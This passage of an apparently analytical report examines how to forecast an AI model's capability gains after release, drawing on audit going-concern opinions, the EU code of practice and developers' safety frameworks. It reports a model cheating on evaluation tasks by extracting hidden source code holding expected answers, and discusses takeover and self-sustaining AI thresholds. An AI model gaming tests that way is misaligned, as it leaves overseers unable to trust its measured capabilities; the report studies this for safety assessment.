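3. They estimated how well the enhancements combine, both within each type and across types.
4. They calculated the total gain available at each date and drew a line through the results.

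The third step, combining different types of enhancement, matters most. Lifland and colleagues count the largest gain in full, raise the second largest to the power of M, the third to the power of M², and so on, and multiply the results. M is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how well the types add to each other, and they chose 0.6. Gains of 100 and 10 then combine to 100 × 10^0.6, or about 400, where simple multiplication would give 1,000.

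The resulting line rises by one order of magnitude a year. In other words, a year of new enhancements improves a model as much as ten times more training compute would. But M was largely a guess, and other defensible values change the answer considerably:

| M | Orders of magnitude per year | Equivalent growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 times |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 6 times |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 10 times |
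| 0.8 | 1.6 | 40 times |

For the fictional Marlin 1, ten times more training compute meant 12 extra hacking tasks. If the testers had found the better prompting methods in February and started from 38 tasks instead of 30, the central estimate for a year later would have been 50 tasks, with a full range of 45 to 57. That whole range is below the threshold of 60, but in the example somebody got the model to 62, so an assessor who used SaferAI's range without a further safety margin would have given the wrong answer.

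Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the figure too seriously and call their data insufficient. Published papers rarely combine many enhancements and measure the joint effect. In one case where they could check, their intuition had been wrong. They had assumed that a newer scaffold, LATS, simply replaced an older one, ReAct, but on a benchmark of questions that require several facts, the gain from using both was slightly larger than the product of their separate gains.

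Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Researchers tend to publish results on tasks where their method does well, and newer enhancements often use more compute, so the trend may be too steep. The list also leaves out enhancements that nobody had measured in a usable way, which could make the trend too shallow. Enhancing a single model must also bring diminishing returns at some point. Lifland and colleagues consider it practically impossible to enhance GPT-2 until it matches GPT-4 at competitive programming. This limit doesn't show up in published results because researchers keep moving to newer models.

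To address this, they propose experiments that hold the base model fixed, try many combinations of enhancements, and track scores on dangerous tasks directly. The estimate also needs new data because their list ends in October 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

A newer estimate comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and how well its base model predicts text. Among models whose base models predict text equally well, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight score rose by 13.3. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

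If that share applied to hacking, an assessor could put it into the trend formula. With s as the share of progress that does not come from better base models,

growth = 2^(s × t/d)

For a doubling time of 4.7 months and s = 0.52, the growth in a year is about 2.5 times instead of 5.9. Across the interval for s, growth ranges from 1.9 to 3.8 times.

This calculation shows what a forecast for one model would need, but the inputs are not good enough to rely on. Ivanov compares different models released at different times rather than following one model over time. The gains include reinforcement learning that only someone with the weights and a large budget could apply to an old base model, so the figure may be too high for a closed model that its developer does not train further. The figure leaves out scaffolds that customers build after release. A share measured on a general index may not hold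 for hacking or biology.

The result also seems to conflict with *Prescriptive Scaling*, which found that on four of six tasks the best score for a given amount of pretraining compute stayed fairly stable over time. Part of the difference may be that Ivanov's sample consists entirely of reasoning models, whose developers were spending much more on post-training than before. If so, the answer would depend on how much effort developers put into post-training in a given year.

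### How past trends have held up

Anyone who extended a recent trend in the past few years would mostly have predicted too little progress in the best models:

| Measure | Earlier pace | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's time horizon for hacking | Doubling every 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | New estimate of 4.7 months in February 2026 |
| The same measure | Doubling every 4.7 months | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially above the trend |
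| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Pace before April 2024 | 90% faster |
| METR's time horizon | Pace before October 2024 | 40% faster |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fall of about 0.022 a year until early 2026 | Fall of about 0.156 a year |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports the two accelerations in 2024 and notes that they roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. The figures for OpenAI's loss come from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which analysed the results of 13 models on text from OpenAI's own code.

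The five failures in these rows are not independent, because several of the measures draw on the same few models, and a single change, such as the arrival of reasoning training, can break many trends at once. This is a reason for an assessor to be more cautious, since forecasts that agree may all be wrong together.

The break in OpenAI's loss could also have misled a forecaster in the opposite direction. Loss began to fall about seven times faster, but Radar Digital notes that measures of capability did not speed up as much. A forecaster who used the old formula to convert the new losses into capabilities would have expected too much.

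Forecasts of hacking ability also seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. Pimpale and colleagues expected models in a simple scaffold with 2 million tokens to reach 90% on Cybench in June 2027. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all of AISI's longest hacking tasks in a simple scaffold with a similar token limit. This is only indirect evidence because the two sets of tasks differ, but it suggests that the predicted date was too late by a year or more. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than they predicted because almost all their data came from models built before reasoning training.

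Their software forecasts for January 2026 were 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best published methods. A result of 70% would be well above one forecast and well below the other. Anyone who issues such a forecast has to state the scaffold and the token budget. Otherwise the forecast may be impossible to score, because readers can later pick whichever comparison they like.

Claims such as "twice as fast" also need care. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. A 90% acceleration on an index therefore describes the change in index scores, and doesn't establish that capability itself grew 90% faster. For an assessor who cares about a threshold, a forecast of the specific tasks that define it is more reliable.

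### The objection that evaluations cannot predict

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because a model that fails a task might succeed with a better scaffold or more training. In the paper's main example, GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of the flaws in a test about a common type of software bug. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

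Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model may not show a weaker form of a dangerous ability early enough for developers to prepare, though developers often assume it will. The full ability may follow the weaker one in less time than the interval between tests, or both may appear together because one improvement causes both. A better elicitation method, for example, could bring out both without any new training.

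The evidence supports them on upper bounds. Most of the large gains on closed models described earlier were capabilities that the first tests had missed. A test that a model passes completely is even less informative, because it doesn't show how much more the model can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argues that low scores on hard benchmarks gave a rough ceiling for a time, but that by early 2026 models had improved too much for this to work well.

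They claim that evaluations cannot *reliably* predict specific future capabilities. The broken trends support this, especially for the best new models. But an unreliable forecast can still be informative. In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, the better methods typically missed by 8 to 10 points over short periods, which is much better than having no idea. Most of the trend breaks went in the same direction, so a forecaster could have done better by widening the range upwards.

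Barnett and Thiergart worry most about a larger model that nobody has trained yet. Forecasting for one released model also differs from that case because the weights exist, so an assessor can fine-tune and test them repeatedly. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that an evaluator only has to find what human attackers could find. They add that this requires the evaluator to be better at it than the attackers, which is hard to ensure once the weights are public and impossible to confirm against a well-resourced state.

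Their objection therefore rules out stating that a model *cannot* reach a threshold within the year, but the assessor can still give a probability, provided they explain where it comes from. A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), proposes that regulators require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including those about future models. For a twelve-month forecast, the assumptions would include the doubling time, the share of progress that reaches an existing model, the largest token budget a user is likely to afford, and whether the developer will train the model further. The share of progress is currently the hardest to justify.

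## What company policies and EU rules require about future capability

Some rules for advanced AI models already cover what may happen after release. A few require the developer to state a view of the future, as an auditor does about a company's survival. Others only require the developer to retest the model after something changes.

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses that risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice, describes one way to meet those duties. Independent experts led the drafting over nine months and assumed the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. A company that signs the Code can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General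 FAQ*, but the Act still applies to it.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties, including with fines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24.

Companies that sign the Code write two kinds of document. A Framework describes how the company manages risk across all its models. A Model Report covers one model, and the company normally has to submit it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The public gets summaries at most. Both contain statements about the future, but those statements differ in subject and in how far ahead they extend.

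### What the tests before release must cover

The Code requires "state-of-the-art" elicitation. Developers have to adapt the scaffold, tools and inference compute, fine-tune the model and work on the prompts. At a minimum, they must match two groups of people:

- those who might misuse the model, in their skill at getting dangerous results out of it
- its expected users, in the scaffolds and tools they will have

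When assessing expected users, the developer has to consider any product it plans or is considering for the model. It also has to consider existing products that use similar models, if it knows of them and cannot rule out that its own model will be used the same way.

Strict compliance with the Code would catch much of what earlier tests missed. OpenAI, for example, nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of games by switching on two features that its own products already used. The Code would require a test of dangerous capabilities to include such features. A developer would also struggle to justify testing only the ordinary version of a model if a version with more parallel compute goes on sale the same day.

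Good elicitation takes time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. SecureBio had about 15 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These requirements extend only a short way into the future. In the Marlin example, they cover the June agent product if the company was already considering it in February, but not the December scaffold, which somebody wrote using a model that did not exist in February.

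### A safety margin without a size

For each risk, the developer defines tiers, which correspond roughly to capability thresholds. The tiers have to be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached the highest one. (On this wording, OpenAI would need a further tier for cybersecurity, because GPT-6 Astra has already reached Critical.)

When the developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin. The margin must allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", capability that the assessment failed to elicit, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", and the chance that users will get around the safeguards.

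The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Marlin 1 solved 30 tasks in February and 62 by December, passing the threshold of 60. Its developer would have needed a margin of more than 30 tasks to foresee this, and would then have had to treat the February score as too close to the threshold.

Adding SaferAI's estimates to the 8 tasks that the testers had missed would have given an estimated margin of only 20 to 27 tasks, and the company could have released the model without further safeguards.

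The requirement to consider past accuracy could improve such margins over time. If a developer's last five models each gained 25 tasks after release, a margin of 10 for the next one would be hard to defend. But few developers could produce such a record today.

The Code could help create this record. It requires developers to give independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of a model and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed. An evaluator with this access could repeat the February tests every few months with the newest scaffolds. The Code also suggests public leaderboards and monitoring of software repositories and forums.

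### Risks that will soon be unacceptable

A developer may go ahead only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that the risks will "soon" stop being acceptable, the Code also requires it to first take steps to ensure that they "are and will remain acceptable". It may have to add safeguards, restrict access or keep the model off the market.

This condition is the closest thing in the Code to a going-concern judgment, because the developer has to judge what will happen to the model and act on that judgment before release. But the Code does not define "soon". An auditor knows that a loan due in month eight falls within the twelve-month period, whereas a developer who expects trouble in month eight could argue that this is not soon, and an evaluator could disagree.

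The standard of proof is also unclear. "Reasonably foreseeable" presumably covers a new agent product that the company has already scheduled. It may not cover a scaffold that outsiders could write, even if the company thinks it more likely than not that they eventually will.

### The conditions that would change the answer

The Model Report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the margin. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For Marlin 1, a useful list might include:

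- anyone solves 45 or more of the 100 tasks with the model
- the cost of ten parallel attempts falls by half
- the company starts to sell fine-tuning
- somebody steals the weights
- a newer model becomes available that writes much better scaffolds

A list like this shows the company's staff what to watch for. It also makes the justification easier to criticise, because outsiders who saw it could point out a condition that was missing or had already come true.

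The American audit standard AS 2415 prohibits conditional conclusions, whereas the Code requires the developer to reach a firm conclusion today and list the conditions that would overturn it. The Code does not require the developer to estimate how likely each condition is, so a developer could list "better scaffolds" as a condition while privately expecting them within three months.

The Code requires a separate estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". Two developers could use the same word for very different probabilities, and nobody could later score either estimate for accuracy.

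### Six-month plans and estimated dates

The Model Report also has to describe, at a high level, how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so. The developer has to explain how future versions and more advanced models may differ in what they can do, and which new safeguards it intends to add.

This is valuable because outsiders usually learn about a developer's further training only after it happens. The AI Office could see, for example, that a company planned several more months of reinforcement learning on software tasks. But a developer's plan doesn't cover what customers, or people who steal the model, will do with it. The Code also groups new versions of the model with its successors, so the description doesn't have to separate capability added to the model from the capability of its successors. Signatories and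 the AI Office treat all this information as "subject to change".

The only forecast the Code explicitly requires is in the company's Framework. For each risk with defined tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. After releasing a model, it must also make its best efforts to gather information for these estimates.

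The forecast concerns whichever of the company's models is best at the time. Suppose Marlin's developer had estimated in February that it would have a model capable of solving more than 60 tasks "between December and March". Both Marlin 1 with its new scaffold in December and Marlin 2, which solved 78 the following February, would have made the forecast correct. The AI Office could not have told from the range whether to worry about a model customers were already using or one still in training.

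The company must also keep its Framework suitable as circumstances change. At least every twelve months after a release, it must assess whether its procedures are adequate, given how it expects people to develop and use its models over the next twelve months. A going-concern judgment also covers at least twelve months, but this assessment concerns the company's procedures rather than any model's capability.

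Companies can satisfy many of these headings with very little forecasting. METR (2025) published a template for a company framework, based mainly on the Code, with example wording and blanks to fill in, but warned that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### When a developer has to look again

A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the report's justification. The Code's examples include further post-training, additional tools, more inference compute, changes in how people use the model, serious incidents, and better evaluation methods that show the old results to be inaccurate.

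If the developer makes the change itself and puts it on the market, it must complete the new assessment and the update before doing so. If the change comes from elsewhere, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete both after it learns of the change.

The table applies these rules to Marlin 1, assuming that its developer has signed the Code:

| Month | What happens | Best score | What the developer would have to do |
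|---|---|---|---|
| April | Outsiders use better prompts | 38 | Update only if it thinks the result materially undermines its justification |
| June | The company sells an agent product | 47 | Probably complete an update before the product goes on sale |
| September | Prices fall and users run ten attempts at once | 55 | Probably update within a reasonable time after it notices |
| December | Somebody writes a better scaffold with a newer model | 62 | Update within a reasonable time after it finds out |

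The rule would work best for the June product. The company would test the browser and memory before customers got them, and would find a score of 47 instead of relying on the February score of 30. In December, however, the update would come after the model had crossed the threshold, and could come much later if the person with the new scaffold told nobody.

The rule leaves room for disagreement about what counts as a material change. For example, OpenAI reused its earlier biological results for GPT-6 Astra's always-on agents. The Code allows a developer to reuse an earlier assessment if it is still appropriate. Reuse would be reasonable here only if longer runs added little to the model's capability in biology, and a developer needs a test or a forecast to know whether they do.

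A developer's most capable models need an updated report at least every six months, even if nothing else has triggered one. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and *affordances* (roughly, the tools, computing power and access it has) have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is as safe as, or safer than, one that the developer has already assessed.

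The exception for unchanged models could undermine the rule. Marlin 1's weights are identical in September and February, so a developer that looks only at the weights might conclude that no update is due. To know whether the model's capabilities have changed, the developer would have to test it again with current methods, but the exception appears to excuse that testing.

The six-month rule also stops applying when a model is no longer among the developer's best. Marlin 1 would lose its regular reviews when Marlin 2 came out, although customers might still use it.

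### The plan to pool forecasts

The companies that signed the Code meet with the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce. At its third meeting, in March 2026, the taskforce discussed how to estimate when models will reach higher risk tiers. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that one option was to combine companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. The Code already permits companies to take such joint forecasts into account.

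A company that gives its own date reveals something about its next model, so it has a commercial reason to be vague. It may be more open if the organiser pools the companies' forecasts, removes the names and publishes only the combined result. Pooling would also give a better starting point to small companies that cannot afford a forecasting team.

A pooled date cannot replace a company's own estimate. Suppose five companies expect to reach a tier in 5, 9, 12, 15 and 24 months, which gives a median of 12 months. If the company that expects to get there in 5 months cites the median in its Framework, it misleads the AI Office about the case that matters most. The companies may also all make the same mistake, since they read the same research and extend the same trends.

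The AI Office does not appear to have adopted the idea yet. At the fourth meeting, on July 17, 2026, it presented ways to learn from how people use models after release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), which mentions no decision on joint forecasts. The European Commission's October guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), covers a different part of the Code. It explains who within a company should oversee, manage, monitor and check the company's risks. This could help settle who should approve a forecast, but the guidance does not cover how to make one.

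### What Anthropic tried and gave up

Anthropic tried to be more specific in its policy, which it first published in September 2023 and has revised eight times since. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and includes a record of the changes.

The early versions used *effective compute*, a measure close to the compute-equivalent gain that counts both extra training compute and better algorithms.

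| Version | When Anthropic had to assess again | What it had to do about later improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | After three months of enhancements, or a fourfold rise in effective compute | Keep a sixfold buffer below the threshold |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | After six months of enhancements, or a fourfold rise in effective compute | Leave headroom and make informal forecasts |
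| 3.4 (July 2026) | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models | Outline plans to monitor and reduce risks |

The sixfold buffer contained an implicit forecast. If enhancements improve a model each year as much as multiplying its training compute by g, the buffer lasts for

months = 12 × log 6 / log g

At SaferAI's central estimate of a tenfold gain a year, that is about 9 months. Across its full range, from fourfold to fortyfold, it is between 6 and 16 months. If these rough figures are right, testing every three months would have left time to react. But a single advance as large as reasoning models could use up the buffer at once.

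Anthropic found that it could not apply the buffer reliably. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several shortfalls, which still appear in Anthropic (2026). It had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not support confident predictions. It relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Some tests also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. One round of evaluations finished three days late because staff wanted more time to improve the elicitation.

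Version 2.0 therefore dropped the number and doubled the interval between tests to six months. Anthropic said that testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of quality.

The second generation of the policy nevertheless required a judgment about the future. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to assess whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant that a moderately resourced group could use the methods. The assessment had to leave a margin in case, in the months after testing, a customer fine-tuned the model or somebody stole and improved it.

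Anthropic also had to informally forecast how much elicitation would improve and how the model would do on the same tasks at the next round of testing. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. That rule protected against bad forecasts because uncertainty led to stronger safeguards.

This came close to a forward-looking opinion because it concerned a particular model, covered the period until the next round of tests and had practical consequences. Anthropic acknowledged that such effects were very hard to estimate and promised to improve the forecasts until people could rely on them for risk judgments.

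### Risk reports instead of forecasts

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models, and some internal ones, as of a *coverage date* no more than 30 days before publication. It must assess the overall risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

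Two events trigger an extra analysis between reports. The first is Anthropic's public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis. A new scaffold built by someone outside Anthropic would not trigger an extra analysis.

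The new policy has advantages. Anthropic's regular reports cover older models for as long as the company offers them publicly, whereas the EU's six-month rule covers only a developer's best models. The reports describe safeguards as well as test scores. Anthropic must also review its previous report, note where its safeguards have changed, and consider whether certain decisions to use models internally still seem reasonable given new information.

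But the policy now requires less about future capability. Anthropic no longer has to include headroom, forecast to the next round of testing, or assume that a model has crossed a threshold if it cannot show that the model is safely below it. The section on the future only has to outline "plans for continuing to monitor and mitigate the relevant risks". The review of past reports covers safeguards and decisions, so Anthropic does not have to check whether its earlier capability forecasts were right.

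Anthropic's policy still involves forecasting in two ways. The company wants the reports to stay "applicable over several months", which implies some allowance for change. Its threshold for automated AI research can also be met if the company observes *or expects* progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause. This forecast has been hard to define, and Anthropic revised the threshold in both April and July 2026.

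Anthropic has given several reasons for moving away from fixed commitments. Setting a precise buffer would have implied knowledge that nobody had, and lists of required safeguards for future models proved too rigid. The company also argues that it cannot keep global risk low on its own, because a developer that paused might fall behind others with weaker protections. Ruling out capabilities was also getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one level of automated research for Claude Opus 4.6 required judgments "more subjective than we would like". A report on overall risk can still be useful when such a judgment is uncertain.

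These reasons explain why Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer better than they explain why it dropped the informal forecasts. A forecast doesn't commit a company to pause, and it can give a wide range if the evidence is weak. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that quantitative predictions might become necessary. SaferAI criticised the 2024 revision for replacing measurable commitments with more general ones, which made it harder for outsiders to hold the company to them. That criticism has more force now, because a company that makes no forecasts can't build a record of forecasting accuracy.

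A developer that justifies a release by pointing to its rivals' risks has less need to estimate how dangerous its own model will become. Anthropic can argue partly on the grounds that other developers' models already pose similar risks, but if this argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that clauses of this kind should apply only in exceptional circumstances.

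### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other large developers have also moved between fixed intervals, warning levels and general promises. Their frameworks from 2025 handled later enhancements in different ways:

| Company | How its 2025 framework handled later improvement | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Treated test results as a lower bound, watched for new elicitation methods, and reassessed after major changes in how it offered a model | How far a model might exceed the lower bound |
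| Google DeepMind | Set alert thresholds to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests | How large the gap between the two levels should be |
| Meta | Tested with tools and scaffolds that attackers could already use, and took account of automated research | How much later tools and research might add |

Google DeepMind's alert threshold comes closest to a forecast. If the company expects a model to gain up to 15 points before the next tests, and the critical level is 60, it can set the alert at 45. Passing a model that scores 40 then implies that the company expects it to stay below 60 until the next round. The company's first framework, in 2024, aimed to test models every three months and after every sixfold increase in effective compute. A flexible alert can respond to faster progress, but outsiders can check a fixed interval more easily.

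Meta's approach mainly guards against missed capability. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI rated its handling of later enhancements at 25%. The score measures how well the framework describes a method, not how well Meta's tests predict future capability, so a company with a higher score could still make worse forecasts. Meta declined to sign the EU Code in July 2025.

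OpenAI signed the Code and has outlined how its safety work fits the Code's requirements, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). OpenAI introduced *safety cases*, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe, in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

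A safety case would be a natural place for a forward-looking opinion. Its central claim could be that nobody will get a given model past a threshold within twelve months, supported by evidence from heavy elicitation and the record of earlier models. But a safety case can also be limited to the claim that the model is safe in its present form. Both of the reviews OpenAI describes happen before public release, so reviewers can judge later enhancements only in advance.

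### Opinions and promises to look again

A forward-looking opinion has to concern a particular model, cover a stated period and express a view of what will happen. Most existing duties lack at least one of these elements:

| Duty | Period | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| EU: safety margin | None stated | An implied opinion on the model |
| EU: risks that will "soon" be unacceptable | Undefined | An opinion on the model, with consequences |
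| EU: conditions that would defeat the justification | None stated | Part of an opinion, without probabilities |
| EU: development plans | Six months | A statement of the developer's intentions |
| EU: dates for higher risk tiers | Chosen by the company | A forecast for the company's best model |
| EU: yearly review of the Framework | Twelve months | A judgment on procedures |
| EU: updated Model Reports | After material changes, and every six months for top models | A promise to look again |
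| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | Until the next full assessment | An informal opinion on the model |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months between reports | Mostly a promise to look again |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Until the next tests | An implied opinion on the model |
| OpenAI and Meta, 2025 | None stated | A careful test, with a promise by OpenAI to look again |

The EU's Model Report comes closest to a complete opinion because it must contain a conclusion, the safety margin behind it and the conditions that would overturn it. If each developer also had to give a probability that its model will reach the next risk tier within a fixed period, the AI Office could compare developers' estimates and later check how accurate they were.

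The AI Office can issue guidance on the Code's concepts, so it could recommend that developers read "soon" as "within twelve months" and give their answer as a number. That might not require a new law or even a new Code. The Office must also review the Code at least every two years.

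## How a forward-looking opinion on an AI model could be written

A fixed period and a probability would make developers' statements easier to compare, but an opinion needs several more parts before anyone can rely on it or check it. Nobody appears to have proposed a going-concern opinion for AI models under that name. Work that mentions both "going concern" and AI is usually about software that helps auditors judge companies. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), for example, outlines a procedure in which an accountant records a judgment before seeing the AI's advice and then explains any disagreement. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) uses the example of an auditor who gives an "unqualified opinion" on the AI in a self-driving car, but only to raise the question of who is responsible if the car then crashes.

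### Safety cases with a fixed period

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, explains that six UK industries use safety cases to argue that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm, and adapts the method to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks.

The version by Clymer and colleagues has a time limit. The developer has to argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated *deployment window* is below an acceptable level, such as 0.1%. Regulators would have to reassess the system before extending the window, much as they renew certificates in other industries. The definition doesn't specify how long the window should be.

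The developer of a fairly weak model can argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. A team of specialists lists ways to cause one, designs harmless tasks that require similar abilities, and fine-tunes the model to do them. If the model still fails, the developer has to show that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability, and that the specialists were about as resourceful as real attackers. The developer also has to show that the model will "continue to be incapable" while people modify it during the window.

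That last claim is effectively a forward-looking opinion. Clymer and colleagues suggest two ways to support it. The developer can monitor the model and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, which works only while the weights are secure. Alternatively, the developer can forecast the model's capability and show a comfortable safety margin.

### A six-month opinion from METR

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, comes closest to a real example of a forward-looking opinion. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at a 50% success rate, then estimated what time horizon OpenAI's models might reach in the next six months. It resampled its data to get a range of growth rates and starting points, and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had a similar model internally 60 days earlier. An estimate near the top of the resulting range was 13 hours 25 minutes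 by April 2026.

METR thought most comparable ways of extending the trend would stay below 20 hours. It considered even 20 hours too low for the two dangers it was assessing: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can keep itself running without human control. It concluded that such models posed a very low risk of an AI takeover if the trend held.

METR's report has many of the parts of an audit opinion, including the period it covers, a method, a list of assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, and a section on "Ways we could be wrong". However, it concerns what OpenAI might develop next, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it doesn't estimate how much customers could add to that model.

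### Following the audit step by step

An audit starts with the managers' own assessment. METR made its forecast itself, but for an opinion on a released model, the developer should make the first forecast, because it knows its product plans, its unpublished elicitation methods and how customers use similar models. It would submit the forecast with the method, data and assumptions behind it.

The assessor then tests that forecast. METR did something similar in its 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR, Anthropic's evidence included a survey that asked 16 staff about the next three months, with modest improvements to scaffolds and tools. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options,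 and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it completely.

An assessor can also vary the inputs, as Brackwell's auditor did with the cash forecast. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. The estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven faulty tasks, and was 3 hours 50 minutes when METR counted the model's cheating as success, but neither change would have altered the conclusion.

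Clymer and colleagues propose going further than most audits do, by having a separate group of experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Regulators would then weigh it against the developer's safety case. Their reason is that people who read only a safety case may not notice what it omits.

The assessor would next list the risks, before counting any safeguards. The list would cover the ways a released model can improve, as well as theft of the weights. The assessor would then estimate the chance of the model crossing a risk threshold if the developer did nothing to prevent it. A model that seems weak at biology only because a filter blocks its answers would belong on the list, since anyone who gets the weights can run the model without the filter.

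The assessor tests the safeguards only after that. Suppose the developer promises to cut off customers who build a dangerous scaffold. A written policy and past decisions to restrict a profitable product would be evidence that it intends to keep the promise. To test whether it can, the assessor could run such a scaffold through ordinary customer accounts and time how long staff take to notice. The assessor would disregard this promise for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot cut off people who run their own copies.

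The last step is a graded conclusion, similar to those in METR's reviews of Anthropic. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests, which is close to a qualified opinion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Similarly, an auditor can approve a company's accounts while warning that the company may not survive.

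An opinion on an AI model should judge separately whether the developer's assessment is sound and whether the model may cross the threshold.

### Where the comparison fails

Auditors measure a shortfall in euros, but AI has no unit that is as widely agreed on. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. If an opinion had set a threshold of 20 hours without specifying how to count cheating, its author and its critics could both have claimed to be right. The problem does not seem to be going away, since the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,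 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The people whose actions decide the outcome are also harder to reach. Brackwell's survival depended on one bank, which the auditor could write to, but a model's future depends on thousands of users, some of whom would hide a successful attack. Instead of asking them, the assessor has to assume how much money, skill and time an attacker has.

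Auditors can draw on a long history of companies that failed or recovered. METR had been publishing forward projections for only about eight months when it wrote its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Because there are few past cases to count, a probability in an AI opinion has to rest mostly on judgment, and the opinion should state this.

### What the opinion has to fix

Heron 1 is a new, fictional closed model that its developer plans to release on March 1, 2027. Its measured time horizon for hacking is two hours at a 50% success rate, and the threshold is eight hours.

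| Element | In the Heron 1 opinion | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The weights the assessor tested, under a file identifier | The developer may train the model further under the same name |
| Access and release type | Closed; customers get the programming interface but no fine-tuning | Someone with the weights can do much more |
| Threshold | Eight-hour hacking tasks, at 50% success, on a named test set; cheating counts as failure | Otherwise people can argue later about whether the model crossed it |
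| Period | March 1, 2027 to February 29, 2028 | "Soon" can mean anything |
| Attackers' resources | A skilled team of five with $100,000 for computing | A government could spend far more |
| Conditions | No further training; no sale of fine-tuning | The developer could otherwise change the model the assessor judged |
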